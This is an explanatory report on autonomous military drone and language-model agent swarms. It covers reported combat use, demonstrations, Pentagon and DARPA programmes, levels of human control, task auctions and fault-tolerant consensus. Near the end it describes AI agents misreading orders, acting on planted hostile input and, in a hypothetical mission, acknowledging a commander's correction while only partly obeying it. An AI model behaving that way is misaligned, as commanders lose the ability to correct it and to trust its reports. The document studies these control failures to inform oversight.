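# Autonomous military agent swarms: how they are controlled, bought, tested and operated

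## What military agent swarms are and what they can do in 2026

A military agent swarm is a group of machines or computer programs that divide a military task among themselves and carry it out without step-by-step direction. Each member is an agent, meaning that it senses, decides and acts towards a goal on its own. The members may be quadcopters, boats, ground vehicles or pure software, with or without weapons. Armed forces want swarms largely because drones take so many people to run. Small quadcopters cause most of the battlefield casualties in Ukraine, yet even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times. A swarm would let one person control many drones. That person would see and decide less of what each drone does,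 which is why much of the debate about military swarms concerns human control.

### Swarms, salvos and formations

In the strict sense, a drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that nobody directs each one individually. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, describing unmanned systems that coordinate across a shared network to reach a specific military objective. The term is also often used loosely for any large number of drones in the air at once. A practical test is whether a change in one member, such as a crash or a missed target, alters what the others do. The usual model is a flock of starlings, in which no bird leads or has a plan of the whole, and the pattern results from a few simple rules that every bird follows.

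A salvo usually fails that test. Crews can fire a group of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles, which entered service more than 20 years ago, so that the first attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next-highest, and so on. The Straits Times counts this as the simplest level of swarming because it stops all the missiles from picking the same tank. But a ranking set before launch can do that without any missile reacting to another.

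A pre-programmed formation is not a swarm either, however well coordinated it looks. In a drone light show, every drone follows a path that somebody wrote beforehand, and if one drops out, the rest keep to their own paths. A mass attack by many pilots also doesn't qualify, because the coordination is among people. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from lorries near Russian air bases. President Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones, with as many operators.

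The Russian V2U attack drone is a borderline case. V2Us coordinate by sight, using wing colours that mark each drone's place in a queue. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the second. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. This counts as a crude swarm because one drone's failure changes another's behaviour. It can also fail in a way that a single drone cannot. A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. The group then attacks in the wrong order even though every drone is following its rule. Engineers call this behaviour emergent because it comes from the interaction between drones and was not programmed into any one of them.

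Under this definition, a swarm may or may not have a leader. Perdix, an American research swarm, had none. A U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet describes its drones as sharing "a distributed brain" and adjusting when the number of drones changes. The four drones that American troops flew at Camp Blanding in 2026 did have a leader, which guided the other three. Losing contact with that leader has different consequences for a commander than losing contact with any single Perdix drone.

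### Swarms in combat

Israel has the best-known claim to the first use of a drone swarm in combat. *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets* (Eshel, 2021) reports that during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, a new company of Israel's paratroopers brigade flew drones that worked in groups to gather intelligence, find targets and attack them. The public evidence is thin. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* traces the military's acknowledgement to one company commander, "Major M.", in an interview with the Israeli outlet Walla. RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* says the drones struck "dozens" of targets in concert with other munitions, and calls the group a true swarm whose members made collective decisions. But the Straits Times says it is unclear how the drones communicated, and ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real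 combat*, relaying New Scientist, describes a single network of drones with a human issuing the commands. According to UAS Vision, the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar told reporters that he considered the attacks a significant milestone, but that it was not clear they were the world's first by a swarm. These reports are good evidence that networked drones attacked under human command, but weak evidence that the drones decided anything among themselves.

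In Ukraine, software from the company Swarmer runs small groups of drones, and one officer said that his unit had used it more than 100 times. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how a mission runs. The operator sets a zone in which the swarm looks for enemy positions. A reconnaissance drone sends back video with possible targets marked, and the operator orders a strike on one. The drones then decide which bomber goes when, based on each one's distance from the target, battery level and remaining munitions. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is gone.

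The typical Swarmer group has three drones, one scout and two bombers. The company has tested 25 drones together, was preparing a test of 100 and designed the software for up to 690, which is 230 times the usual number. The phrase "one operator" overstates the saving in people, because a Swarmer crew also includes a planner and a navigator. That makes three people for three drones, which is still far fewer people per drone than six for one.

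Pasika ("apiary"), made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, is less autonomous. Its drones navigate themselves to an area the operator has chosen and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and tells the drones to strike them. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that Pasika had worked very well against massed Russian assaults that came too fast for individually flown drones, but this is one user's impression, without figures to support it.

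The number of drones in an attack over Ukraine does not show whether they operated as a swarm. On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front, to a depth of 20 km. The Straits Times says only that swarms "may have played a role", and 400 pilots could produce the same number. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mostly because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to scale up. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention had not yet lived up to its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

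### Demonstrations and test beds

The biggest groups have flown in demonstrations. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California. *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration* reports that the drones made decisions collectively, and the fact sheet also lists adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the group closed up when it lost members. These behaviours do not include attacking a target. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in June 2017 that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group had surpassed the Perdix number by flying 119 small fixed-wing drones together. In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University published a flight in *Science Robotics* in which ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest using only onboard sensors and computers. The Zhejiang flight is the more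 impressive demonstration of autonomy, but neither Chinese flight is much evidence of what the Chinese military has in service.

The first American swarm test with live warheads took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026. DefenseScoop, citing a Pentagon video and an unnamed official, reports that on 8 January troops launched four first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally steers through a camera on the nose. One acted as leader and guided the other three into a column of inflatable tanks, where they exploded almost together. The official said that a single operator commanded drones of three different types. Auterion (2026), whose Nemyx software coordinated the attack, describes three drones striking three separate targets in a press release datelined 13 January. The two counts are consistent if the leader carried no warhead, and 13 January may be the date of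 the announcement rather than the test.

Auterion says that the operator assigned objectives and authorised the lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation, target allocation and the final approach. If one drone goes down, according to its chief executive Lorenz Meier, another takes over its target. The company calls the setting contested and operationally realistic, which seems generous, since the targets were inflatable tanks on an American range and neither account mentions jamming or return fire. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the swarm had used AI, the official did not specify. The test established that one person can use shared software to send several live warheads at several targets at once, but not how the drones would behave if the enemy interfered or how well they tell a tank from something else.

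Camp Blanding was an early demonstration for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project whose later solicitation asked for at least four aircraft at once with software from several vendors, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Nemyx has also run larger groups. In Munich in December 2025, it linked eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing drones from three manufacturers, with human operators guiding them, according to DroneXL (2025). Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, reported for Janes that Nemyx has handled at least 20 drones in one swarm and that Meier says the design supports hundreds, though the higher figure is a sales claim and has not been demonstrated.

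British work has kept to reconnaissance so far. After testing rival systems from BlueBear, a Saab company, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, gave the army a test bed of eight drones. Soldiers have completed eight weeks of experiments with it, and more trials are due in 2026 and 2027. *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) describes a separate three-week exercise on Salisbury Plain in 2026, in which Australian, American and British soldiers used groups of up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. One operator, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, called the software "pretty simple AI". Soldiers gave the drones an area and a type of mission, and the drones divided the area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images.

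Among swarms whose size is public, those that have used live weapons have mostly had three or four members, and the groups of a hundred or more were unarmed.

### Groups of language-model agents

Everything described so far runs on fixed coordination software. Engineers write the rules for dividing an area or passing on a target before the mission, and the drones apply them. A second kind of swarm has a large language model agent do the planning. The agent reads an order in ordinary language, breaks it into tasks and assigns them to machines or other agents. This kind still exists mostly in plans, studies and company videos.

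The largest effort is American. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They wanted an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Warfare Group, said people should command machines "through plain language", by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities rather than by clicking through menus (DIU, 2026). At present each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. With the orchestrator, one servicemember without special training could in theory direct a whole group (Breaking Defense, 2026).

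On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced that the programme had moved forward. According to the department's text, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the software enables one operator to direct different kinds of unmanned vehicles across several domains, and the results will become public when the challenge ends. The text doesn't include the number of vehicles, an error rate or a measure of how well operators understood what their fleets were doing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. Until the department publishes those results, one-operator control of a mixed fleet by plain language remains a funded goal.

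Fury, made by the American company Scout AI, is the clearest example of what such a system might do. In company footage described by NextGen Defense, Fury confirms a human order for a search-and-destroy mission and sends several ground vehicles into hidden positions. Drones take off from the vehicles, look for the target and share what they see. One then attacks while another keeps watch and produces a report. The video shows a successful run, but not how many runs failed. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that the orchestrating agent gives each machine its task in natural language and changes the plan as the situation changes. Researchers have also looked at a supervisory agent that assigns roles to a team of underwater vehicles based on general guidance from one operator, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*.

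The two kinds can be combined, with an orchestrator translating the order while fixed software keeps the drones from colliding. Any swarm can be disrupted by jamming, a broken link to the operator, a member that sends false messages, behaviour that emerges from interaction, or an operator with too much to watch. Fixed software follows the same rules every time, so testers can run it repeatedly and look for cases the designers missed, such as a V2U losing sight of its neighbour. A language model adds other problems. It may misinterpret an order that seemed clear to the person who gave it, act on hostile text that an enemy has planted in its input, or produce different plans from the same words. Evidence about one kind therefore applies only partly to the other. For example, 100 successful Swarmer missions are little evidence of whether Fury would correctly interpret "hold the bridge".

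### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful human control

Two stock phrases describe where the person stands. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, use a finer scale, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, set out five levels:

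1. A person selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission goals, with no further human part.

Level 3 is the minimal form of "in the loop", and level 4 is "on the loop". Companies use these terms loosely. For example, Uncrewed Systems says Fury sequences its follow-on actions autonomously while keeping an operator "in the loop for supervision", which sounds more like level 4.

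Swarmer's missions look like level 2, since the operator picks from targets shown on video. But the scale fits a single weapon better than a group. One order to a Swarmer group covers every bomb the drones drop until they judge the target destroyed, and two bombers can carry up to 50 small bombs between them. The operator can abort, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit that makes the drones harder to jam. If the limit also applies to the abort command, that command could arrive nearly a minute late. Auterion's drones continue their task even after they lose contact with the operator, the Polish site Chip.pl reports, so nobody can then withdraw the approval.

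"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to say how much of this is enough. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. The group first used it in a 2013 report on British policy, and by May 2014 it was a major theme at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*). Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute part of its success to its vagueness, since governments that could not agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins could still agree that people should stay in control.

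Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two camps on meaningful human control. One sees it as a design principle that helps armies obey the existing law of war and adds no new duty. The other sees it as a separate rule, so a weapon that could meet every existing duty would still be unlawful without it. Horowitz and Scharre worry that the phrase might become a pleasant catchphrase, and propose three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training make control effective. They do not think a person must see the target directly. In their view, a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range still has meaningful control, despite having only seconds to decide and relying wholly on sensors and computers.

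The United States uses a different phrase in its 2012 directive, which requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation. On a natural reading, people can exercise "judgment" before launch, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still change the outcome afterwards. Donovan went further than the directive's wording when he said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the orchestrated system is doing and why.

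Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human operator three functions. The first is to act as a fail-safe by stopping an attack that would break the law of war. The second is to carry responsibility. Without such a person, the commander, the manufacturer and the programmers could each plead a limited role after an unlawful strike, and a court might find that nobody had the intent or recklessness that a crime requires. The third is to exercise moral agency, because a person should make any decision about someone's life, body or property. An operator can perform one of these functions and not another. Someone who picks a target from clear video and then loses the link has made the moral decision and can answer for it, but can no longer act as a fail-safe. An operator who approves forty suggestions in a minute can still refuse any of them, but it is hard to say that he decided each one.

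They reject a single level for all weapons. Levels 1 and 2 are their default. Level 3 may be acceptable for targets that planners know and have mapped in advance, and level 4 for systems that defend ships or bases against incoming fire, such as the American Phalanx gun. Level 5 never counts as meaningful control. They consider swarming a compelling reason to move towards greater human control, because it makes a weapon less predictable. Greater control conflicts with the reason for buying a swarm, which is to spread one person's attention over more machines. The conflict is smaller if the person chooses every target and the software chooses only which drone goes and when. Pasika already works roughly like that, with drones that circle until the operator names a target, but targets must appear slowly enough for one person to look at each.

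## How a swarm turns one order into many actions

Every swarm has to turn one order into a separate job for each member, without sending two drones to the same place or leaving a place out. The operator states a mission and software splits it into tasks. The members then bid for the tasks or receive them from a planner, exchange information until they all have the same information, and act. If a member drops out, the others take over its tasks. A person can influence some of these steps much more easily than others, depending on the swarm's design.

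### From an order to a list of tasks

An order such as "Check the road from the bridge to the farm for vehicles" has to be turned into a list of tasks before any drone can act on it. The tasks might be to photograph the bridge, the crossroads and the farm. With fixed coordination software, the operator does most of this work by marking an area and picking a type of mission. A language-model agent would start from the sentence and would have to infer that the crossroads matters, since the order doesn't mention it. A mistake at this stage is hard to correct later, because drones bid only for tasks on the list.

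People involved in the Pentagon's contest for a plain-language orchestrator disagree about how much a language model should do beyond this step. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how the drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. OpenAI takes part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limits its contribution to functions such as voice control. If the model only translated commands, an operator could read the task list before any drone took off, and fixed software would handle everything after that.

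Scout AI's Fury gives language models a much larger role. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test in central California that began with a single command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth that size on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the driving and flight software, and one drone destroyed a truck without real-time human intervention. Two layers of models interpreted the order before any machine moved, so checking the top model's plan would not have shown an operator how the smaller models interpreted it.

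### Bidding for tasks

Once there is a list of tasks, an auction is a common way to divide them among the drones. Each drone calculates how much flight time, battery power or risk a task would involve and broadcasts the result as a bid. The drone with the lowest bid gets the task.

Suppose drones A, B and C are spread out along the road, and the cost is the number of minutes each would need to reach a place:

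| Drone | Bridge | Crossroads | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 13 | 8 | 4 |

In the simplest auction, the group accepts the lowest bid in the table, removes that drone and that task, and repeats. A gets the bridge with a bid of 2 minutes, and C gets the farm with a bid of 4. B is left with the crossroads at 8, for a total of 14 minutes of flying. This is a poor plan because B flies over the bridge on its way to the crossroads, while A, which started between the two, turns back to the bridge. If A and B swapped tasks, the total would be 10 minutes. The simple auction can't make this swap because it never reopens a task once a drone has won it. More elaborate auctions allow swaps or adjust prices over several rounds, which produces better plans but requires more messages.

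Now suppose C crashes on take-off. The other two stop receiving its regular status messages and, after a set delay, put the farm up for auction again. Each bids the extra minutes it would need to reach the farm after its current task. A would need 9 from the bridge and B 4 from the crossroads, so B wins and reaches the farm after 12 minutes. A completely new plan could get a drone there after 7 minutes, by sending A to the crossroads and then the farm, and B to the bridge. But re-auctioning one task takes few messages and doesn't change the other drones' tasks, which matters much more with 500 drones than with two.

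The length of the delay is a compromise. A drone that flies behind a hill also loses contact, and if the others don't wait long enough, they will reassign a task it is still carrying out. Drones with cameras would then take a duplicate photograph, but armed drones could strike a target that the first drone has already hit.

Reassignment also changes what an operator has approved. Suppose the task at the farm was an attack, and the operator approved it when C was 4 minutes away. B would carry it out after 12 minutes, perhaps with a different warhead, and people could have walked into the area by then. Designers can require new approval whenever an armed task passes to another drone, but then the swarm needs a working link to the operator just after it has lost a drone, possibly to jamming.

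### Central, leader-led and peer-to-peer coordination

A planner with the whole cost table would have found the 10-minute plan immediately. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) sorts swarms by whether they have such a planner. In a centralised swarm, one leader commands every member or passes tasks down through layers. In a decentralised swarm, the members agree among themselves, for instance by vote or auction, or each reacts to its neighbours. Many roboticists would call only the decentralised kind a swarm.

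For human control it also matters whether the planner sits with the operator or flies with the group, as the lead drone did at Camp Blanding:

| Coordination | Speed | Single point of failure | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Finds a workable plan quickly but is slow to send it to everyone | The planner and its links to the drones | At the planner, before the tasks go out or by issuing a new plan |
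| Leader in the group | Quick while the followers can receive the leader's messages | The leader, unless another drone can replace it | At the leader, which has to pass the change on |
| Peer-to-peer | Members react at once to what is near them, but agreement across the group takes rounds of messages | None | Before launch, or by a broadcast that every member has to receive and accept |

Verbruggen finds that decentralised swarms are easier to enlarge and need less bandwidth, but each member makes decisions from local information and the group's behaviour is harder to predict. Decentralisation makes a swarm hard for an enemy to stop, but also harder for its operator to steer. In 2019 she expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away. That now looks too long given the small groups flying in Ukraine, but the trade-off remains because it comes from the swarm's structure.

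Peer-to-peer swarms also differ in what they can show an operator. An auction produces a list of winners, which software can display before the drones act. Drones that only react to their neighbours, as Russia's V2Us do, never produce such a list. Their operator can know the rule they follow and watch what they do, but has no plan to approve beforehand.

### Agreement when some members are faulty

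The auction worked because all three drones had the same table of bids. Suppose interference stops A's bid for the bridge from reaching B. In B's copy of the table, its own bid of 3 is now the lowest for the bridge, so A and B both fly there. C goes to the farm, and no drone checks the crossroads, although all three followed the rule correctly. To prevent this, the drones need a consensus procedure, an exchange of messages that leaves every working drone with the same answer.

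A silent member is easier to handle because the others can detect the silence. A member with a Byzantine failure keeps sending messages, including false or conflicting ones. If an enemy took over C, C could bid zero for the farm, win the task, and report an empty road. The others would not re-auction the task because C's status messages would keep arriving.

Computer scientists showed in 1980 that if messages carry no signatures, so that one member can misreport what another has sent, a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine failures only if n is at least 3f + 1.

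An example with three drones shows why. Suppose A is faulty and starts a vote on whether to attack by sending "attack" to B but "hold" to C. B and C then send each other the message they received. B has "attack" from A and a report from C that A sent "hold". B would have the same two messages if A were working properly and C were faulty, so it cannot tell which of them is faulty. If the rule is to follow A, which is right when C is the faulty one, then B attacks and C holds. If the rule is to ignore A whenever the reports conflict, a faulty C could block any order that a working A sent.

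Adding a fourth drone solves the problem. If A sends "attack" to B and C but "hold" to D, and the three exchange what they received, each ends up with two messages for attacking and one for holding, and follows the majority. If A is working and D is faulty, B and C each have two correct messages and one false one.

A swarm needs three more members for each additional faulty member it must tolerate. A swarm of 25 tolerates 8, since 3 × 8 + 1 = 25, but a swarm of 24 tolerates only 7. The eight drones in the British army's test bed could tolerate two, and the usual Swarmer group of three could tolerate none. If a swarm of 25 with 8 captured members loses one healthy drone, it has too few members left to tolerate the 8.

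Digital signatures relax the bound, because C can no longer invent a message from A. They help less under jamming, when a drone may not be able to tell a late message from one that nobody sent. A captured drone also still carries a valid key. The bound also assumes that every member can reach every other member. In a thinly connected network, a few faulty drones between two halves of the swarm can control what each half receives from the other.

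Consensus makes the drones consistent but not necessarily correct. Twenty-five working drones with the same camera and recognition software could all agree that an inflatable tank is real. Reaching agreement also takes effort that some tasks don't justify. Designers can let drones act on their own bids when a mistake would only waste a photograph, and require consensus before an attack.

### DICE and swarms of 100,000 agents

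DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants to apply peer-to-peer coordination to groups of AI agents far larger than any swarm in use. Its *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), issued on 10 June, called for proposals for a three-year programme. DARPA argues that a central orchestrator is a single point of failure and a bottleneck, since a complex mission eventually involves more text than one model can handle. But it expects central orchestration to work better for missions with a well-defined workflow, so the case for DICE depends on missions that change in ways nobody planned for.

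The main component is an adaptor, a piece of software on each agent that coordinates the agent with the others and controls it while it runs. The agents can come from different vendors and use different models.

DARPA describes an auction as one possible way for the agents to coordinate. A user gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach. An agent that can do part of it bids for that part and broadcasts the rest, while an agent that can do none of it forwards the mission to its neighbours. Once the remainder is small enough, a single agent can volunteer for all of it. The agents therefore split the mission and assign its tasks in the same process, and when one fails, the others re-auction its task without replanning everything else. The operator would have no complete task list at the start, because the agents create the list as they bid. Research teams may propose other methods,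 including learned coordination and elected leaders, as long as no fixed central authority remains.

The second function is to keep language-model agents in their assigned roles, since they tend to drift over a long series of exchanges. If a model's internals are accessible, the adaptor could use activation steering. Engineers record the model's internal activity as it answers the same question with and without a role such as "scout". The difference between the two recordings gives a direction in the model's internal space, and the adaptor can push the model in that direction when it drifts from the role. With closed models, the adaptor can adjust only the agent's memory, permitted tools and assigned role.

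DARPA wants agents to keep their roles for 1,000 reasoning steps in the second phase while an adversary feeds them misleading information, and for 10,000 in the third. The coordination method is supposed to account for how long agents can stay in their roles. If an agent reliably does so for only 1,000 steps, the group should not give it a plan that depends on step 5,000.

*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a briefing for bidders by the programme's manager, argues that groups of agents without outside control lose their alignment (Jha, 2026). Its evidence includes data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one score fell from 0.526 to 0.488 over three days. The drop is small, and 54.8% of the site's active agents showed human influence, according to the same briefing. The result is also weak evidence about agents with a military mission.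 The briefing gives better evidence for decentralised coordination, citing experiments in which peer-to-peer agents outperformed scripted workflows, but Jha acknowledges that such methods have so far scaled only on simple missions.

In DICE, "control" mostly means control by the adaptor. The aim is a group that works without continuous human intervention once a user has assigned the mission, according to DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026). DARPA expects statistical guarantees that the group stays within bounds, but does not require the same starting conditions to produce the same course of action. An adaptor can keep a scout behaving like a scout, but it cannot detect that the commander has changed his mind about the mission. This arrangement would be hard to reconcile with General Donovan's demand for constant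 human understanding.

DARPA's targets rise from 500 agents in the first phase to 5,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. As the group grows, the number of messages it needs to recover from a disturbance has to grow more slowly, in proportion to n² at first, then n log n, and finally n, where n is the number of agents. With logarithms to base 2 and no other multiplying factor, the three growth rates give these totals:

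| Agents | n² | n log n | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | about 4,500 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 25 million | about 61,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | about 1.7 million | 100,000 |

The n² column shows roughly how many messages are sent when every agent messages every other one. If 100,000 agents shared one radio channel and each message took a thousandth of a second, a recovery would take almost four months. It would take 28 minutes with n log n messages and 100 seconds with n messages. DARPA's targets allow about 250,000 messages for a recovery in the first phase, 61,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, although the group becomes 200 times larger. The allowance per agent falls from 500 messages to about 12 and then to one. Real totals could be several times higher, since a method that needs 20 messages per agent also grows in proportion to n.

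The programme has separate targets for the total number of messages in a mission. These are 5,000, 50,000 and 1 million for the three phases, or ten messages per agent in each. DARPA says the totals measure the scale of a mission and the growth rates measure the efficiency of a recovery, but the two sets of numbers don't fit together well. A first-phase recovery that used its full allowance would take 50 times as many messages as the whole mission. A second-phase recovery that did so would also exceed the mission total, while the third-phase total leaves room for about ten such recoveries. DARPA calls the metrics notional and plans to refine them.

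The share of faulty agents the swarm must tolerate also becomes more demanding. Jha lists 20% benign failures in the first phase, 20% Byzantine failures in the second, and 33% failures of an unspecified type in the third. If the last are also Byzantine, 33,000 of 100,000 agents could be sending false messages. That would be just below the classical limit of 33,333, and DARPA wants the group to meet the target while each agent talks to only a few others.

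None of this exists yet. The DICE call closed on 25 August 2026, and the programme has no results. It will work only in simulation, not with physical drones, and its first comparison with a centrally orchestrated system is due in its eighth month.

### Three rules for combining decisions

Even when a swarm's members agree on the facts, they need a rule for turning their separate readings into one action. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, calls this the composition rule and describes three versions in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). Under an individual-threshold rule, a small group attacks only when each member's own targeting threshold is met. Under an enough-members rule, an operation succeeds when enough drones reach their targets, and planners accept the loss of the rest. Under a one-leader rule, a lead drone coordinates and the others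 follow.

A swarm's decision rule can matter more than its sensors. For example, five drones might estimate the probability that a vehicle is a tank at 95%, 93%, 92%, 85% and 60%, with a threshold of 90% for attacking. The swarm attacks if the rule requires three of the five drones to pass the threshold, but not if it requires all five. If a leader decides for the group, the result depends on which drone leads, because the one at 95% would choose to attack and the one at 60% would not.

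People make the decision at a different stage under each rule. For individual thresholds, Oktenli has in mind small Ukrainian teams early in the war, in which people confirmed each engagement and left a record of it. This is the easiest case to trace, but only because people confirmed each engagement. If software checks the threshold, the last person to make a decision was whoever set it at 90%, perhaps months earlier and without any particular vehicle in mind.

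Under the enough-members rule, the main human decision comes before launch, when a commander chooses the targets, the number of drones and the losses he will accept. Oktenli argues that responsibility then spreads across the whole group, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. The rule alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't determine who chooses the targets. Operation Spider's Web could succeed without every drone getting through, yet each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so a person also made a decision at every target. It becomes hard to say who is responsible when software also chooses the targets.

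When a swarm follows one leader, the person who set the leader's parameters makes the decision. That person is easy to identify but may not have understood what the followers would do once committed. An enemy who misleads the leader also misleads every follower. Oktenli says analysts have often described Russian long-range strike packages as following a single leader. For all three rules, Oktenli cites general research on the war rather than particular operations, so the rules are more useful as types than as a description of what each army does.

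He also argues that engineers and commanders fix the composition rule long before a swarm flies, and that if the design never required a human decision, nobody can find one afterwards. This holds for a swarm with a single rule, but it is less clear for one that can change its rule during a mission. DICE, for example, would let agents elect leaders and replace them as conditions change. A simpler swarm could also switch rules, following a leader until the enemy shoots the leader down and then holding auctions among the survivors. Its designers would have chosen both rules in advance, but the commander who set the leader's parameters might have considered only the first.

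## How commanders lose control of a swarm

Designers can write every rule that a swarm's members follow and still be surprised by what the group does. Suppose eight drones search a valley, each in its own sector, and a drone flies over to help whenever a neighbour reports a vehicle. One drone mistakes a barn for a lorry. Its neighbours come to look, make the same mistake and report a vehicle too, which draws in their own neighbours. Soon all eight are circling the barn, although no rule told them to abandon the search. Testing one drone alone would have shown that it sometimes mistakes a barn for a lorry, but not that this mistake could draw in the whole swarm.

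### Why a group is harder to control than one machine

Hälterlein (2025) argues in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that military swarms modelled on insects and birds inherit the unpredictability of natural swarms along with the adaptability that armies want. The argument is based on complexity theory and military documents, not tests, but it explains why stricter rules can also make a swarm less adaptable. For example, a rule that keeps each drone in its sector would stop it from being drawn to the barn, but also from helping a neighbour that has found a real convoy.

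*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two effects of interaction in groups of language-model agents. Interaction makes some existing failures more or less common, as with the barn, and it creates failures that no member could have alone. A collision is a simple case of the second effect. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, a drone boat stalled during a U.S. Navy test off California in July 2025, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a boat from another manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck.

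Errors also spread because members share data and software. Loizos (2025), in *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, relays that more than a dozen drone boats failed in a single Navy exercise in May 2025, and that sailors warned of possible loss of life. So many failures in one exercise suggest a common cause rather than separate breakdowns. Anduril, the American company whose systems were involved, told Reuters that other failures the agency had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. But when machines share software, whether they fail together matters more than the total number of failures.

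Finally, an order to abort has to reach every member of the swarm. If a commander disables only one drone, the others take over its tasks, just as they would if enemy fire had destroyed it. If each drone has an independent 98% chance of receiving the order, all the drones in a swarm of 25 will receive it only about 60% of the time.

### Six ways to lose control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six control failures of military agents built on language models. Five can happen with a single agent, and the sixth occurs only in a group. Sahoo derives the failures from what such agents can do, not from military incidents, and illustrates several with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing.

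The first way commanders lose control is when an agent misreads an order. An operator who says "secure the crossing" may mean that the drones should watch it and report, while the agent interprets this as an order to stop anyone from using it. An enemy can encourage the mistake by planting a false report of an imminent attack. Authenticating the order doesn't prevent the mistake, because the order is genuine. In a swarm, several agents may each interpret the order differently, or one planning agent may pass its misreading to all the others.

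An agent can also acknowledge a correction without fully acting on it. In Sahoo's mission, an enemy feeds in false sensor data after 23 minutes, suggesting a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones treat the data as real. Five minutes later the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. Because the commander sees an acknowledgement and some movement, the drone appears to be obeying. This can happen when an agent replans but treats the correction as one more constraint on the old plan, for instance by choosing a new search route that still passes over the target.

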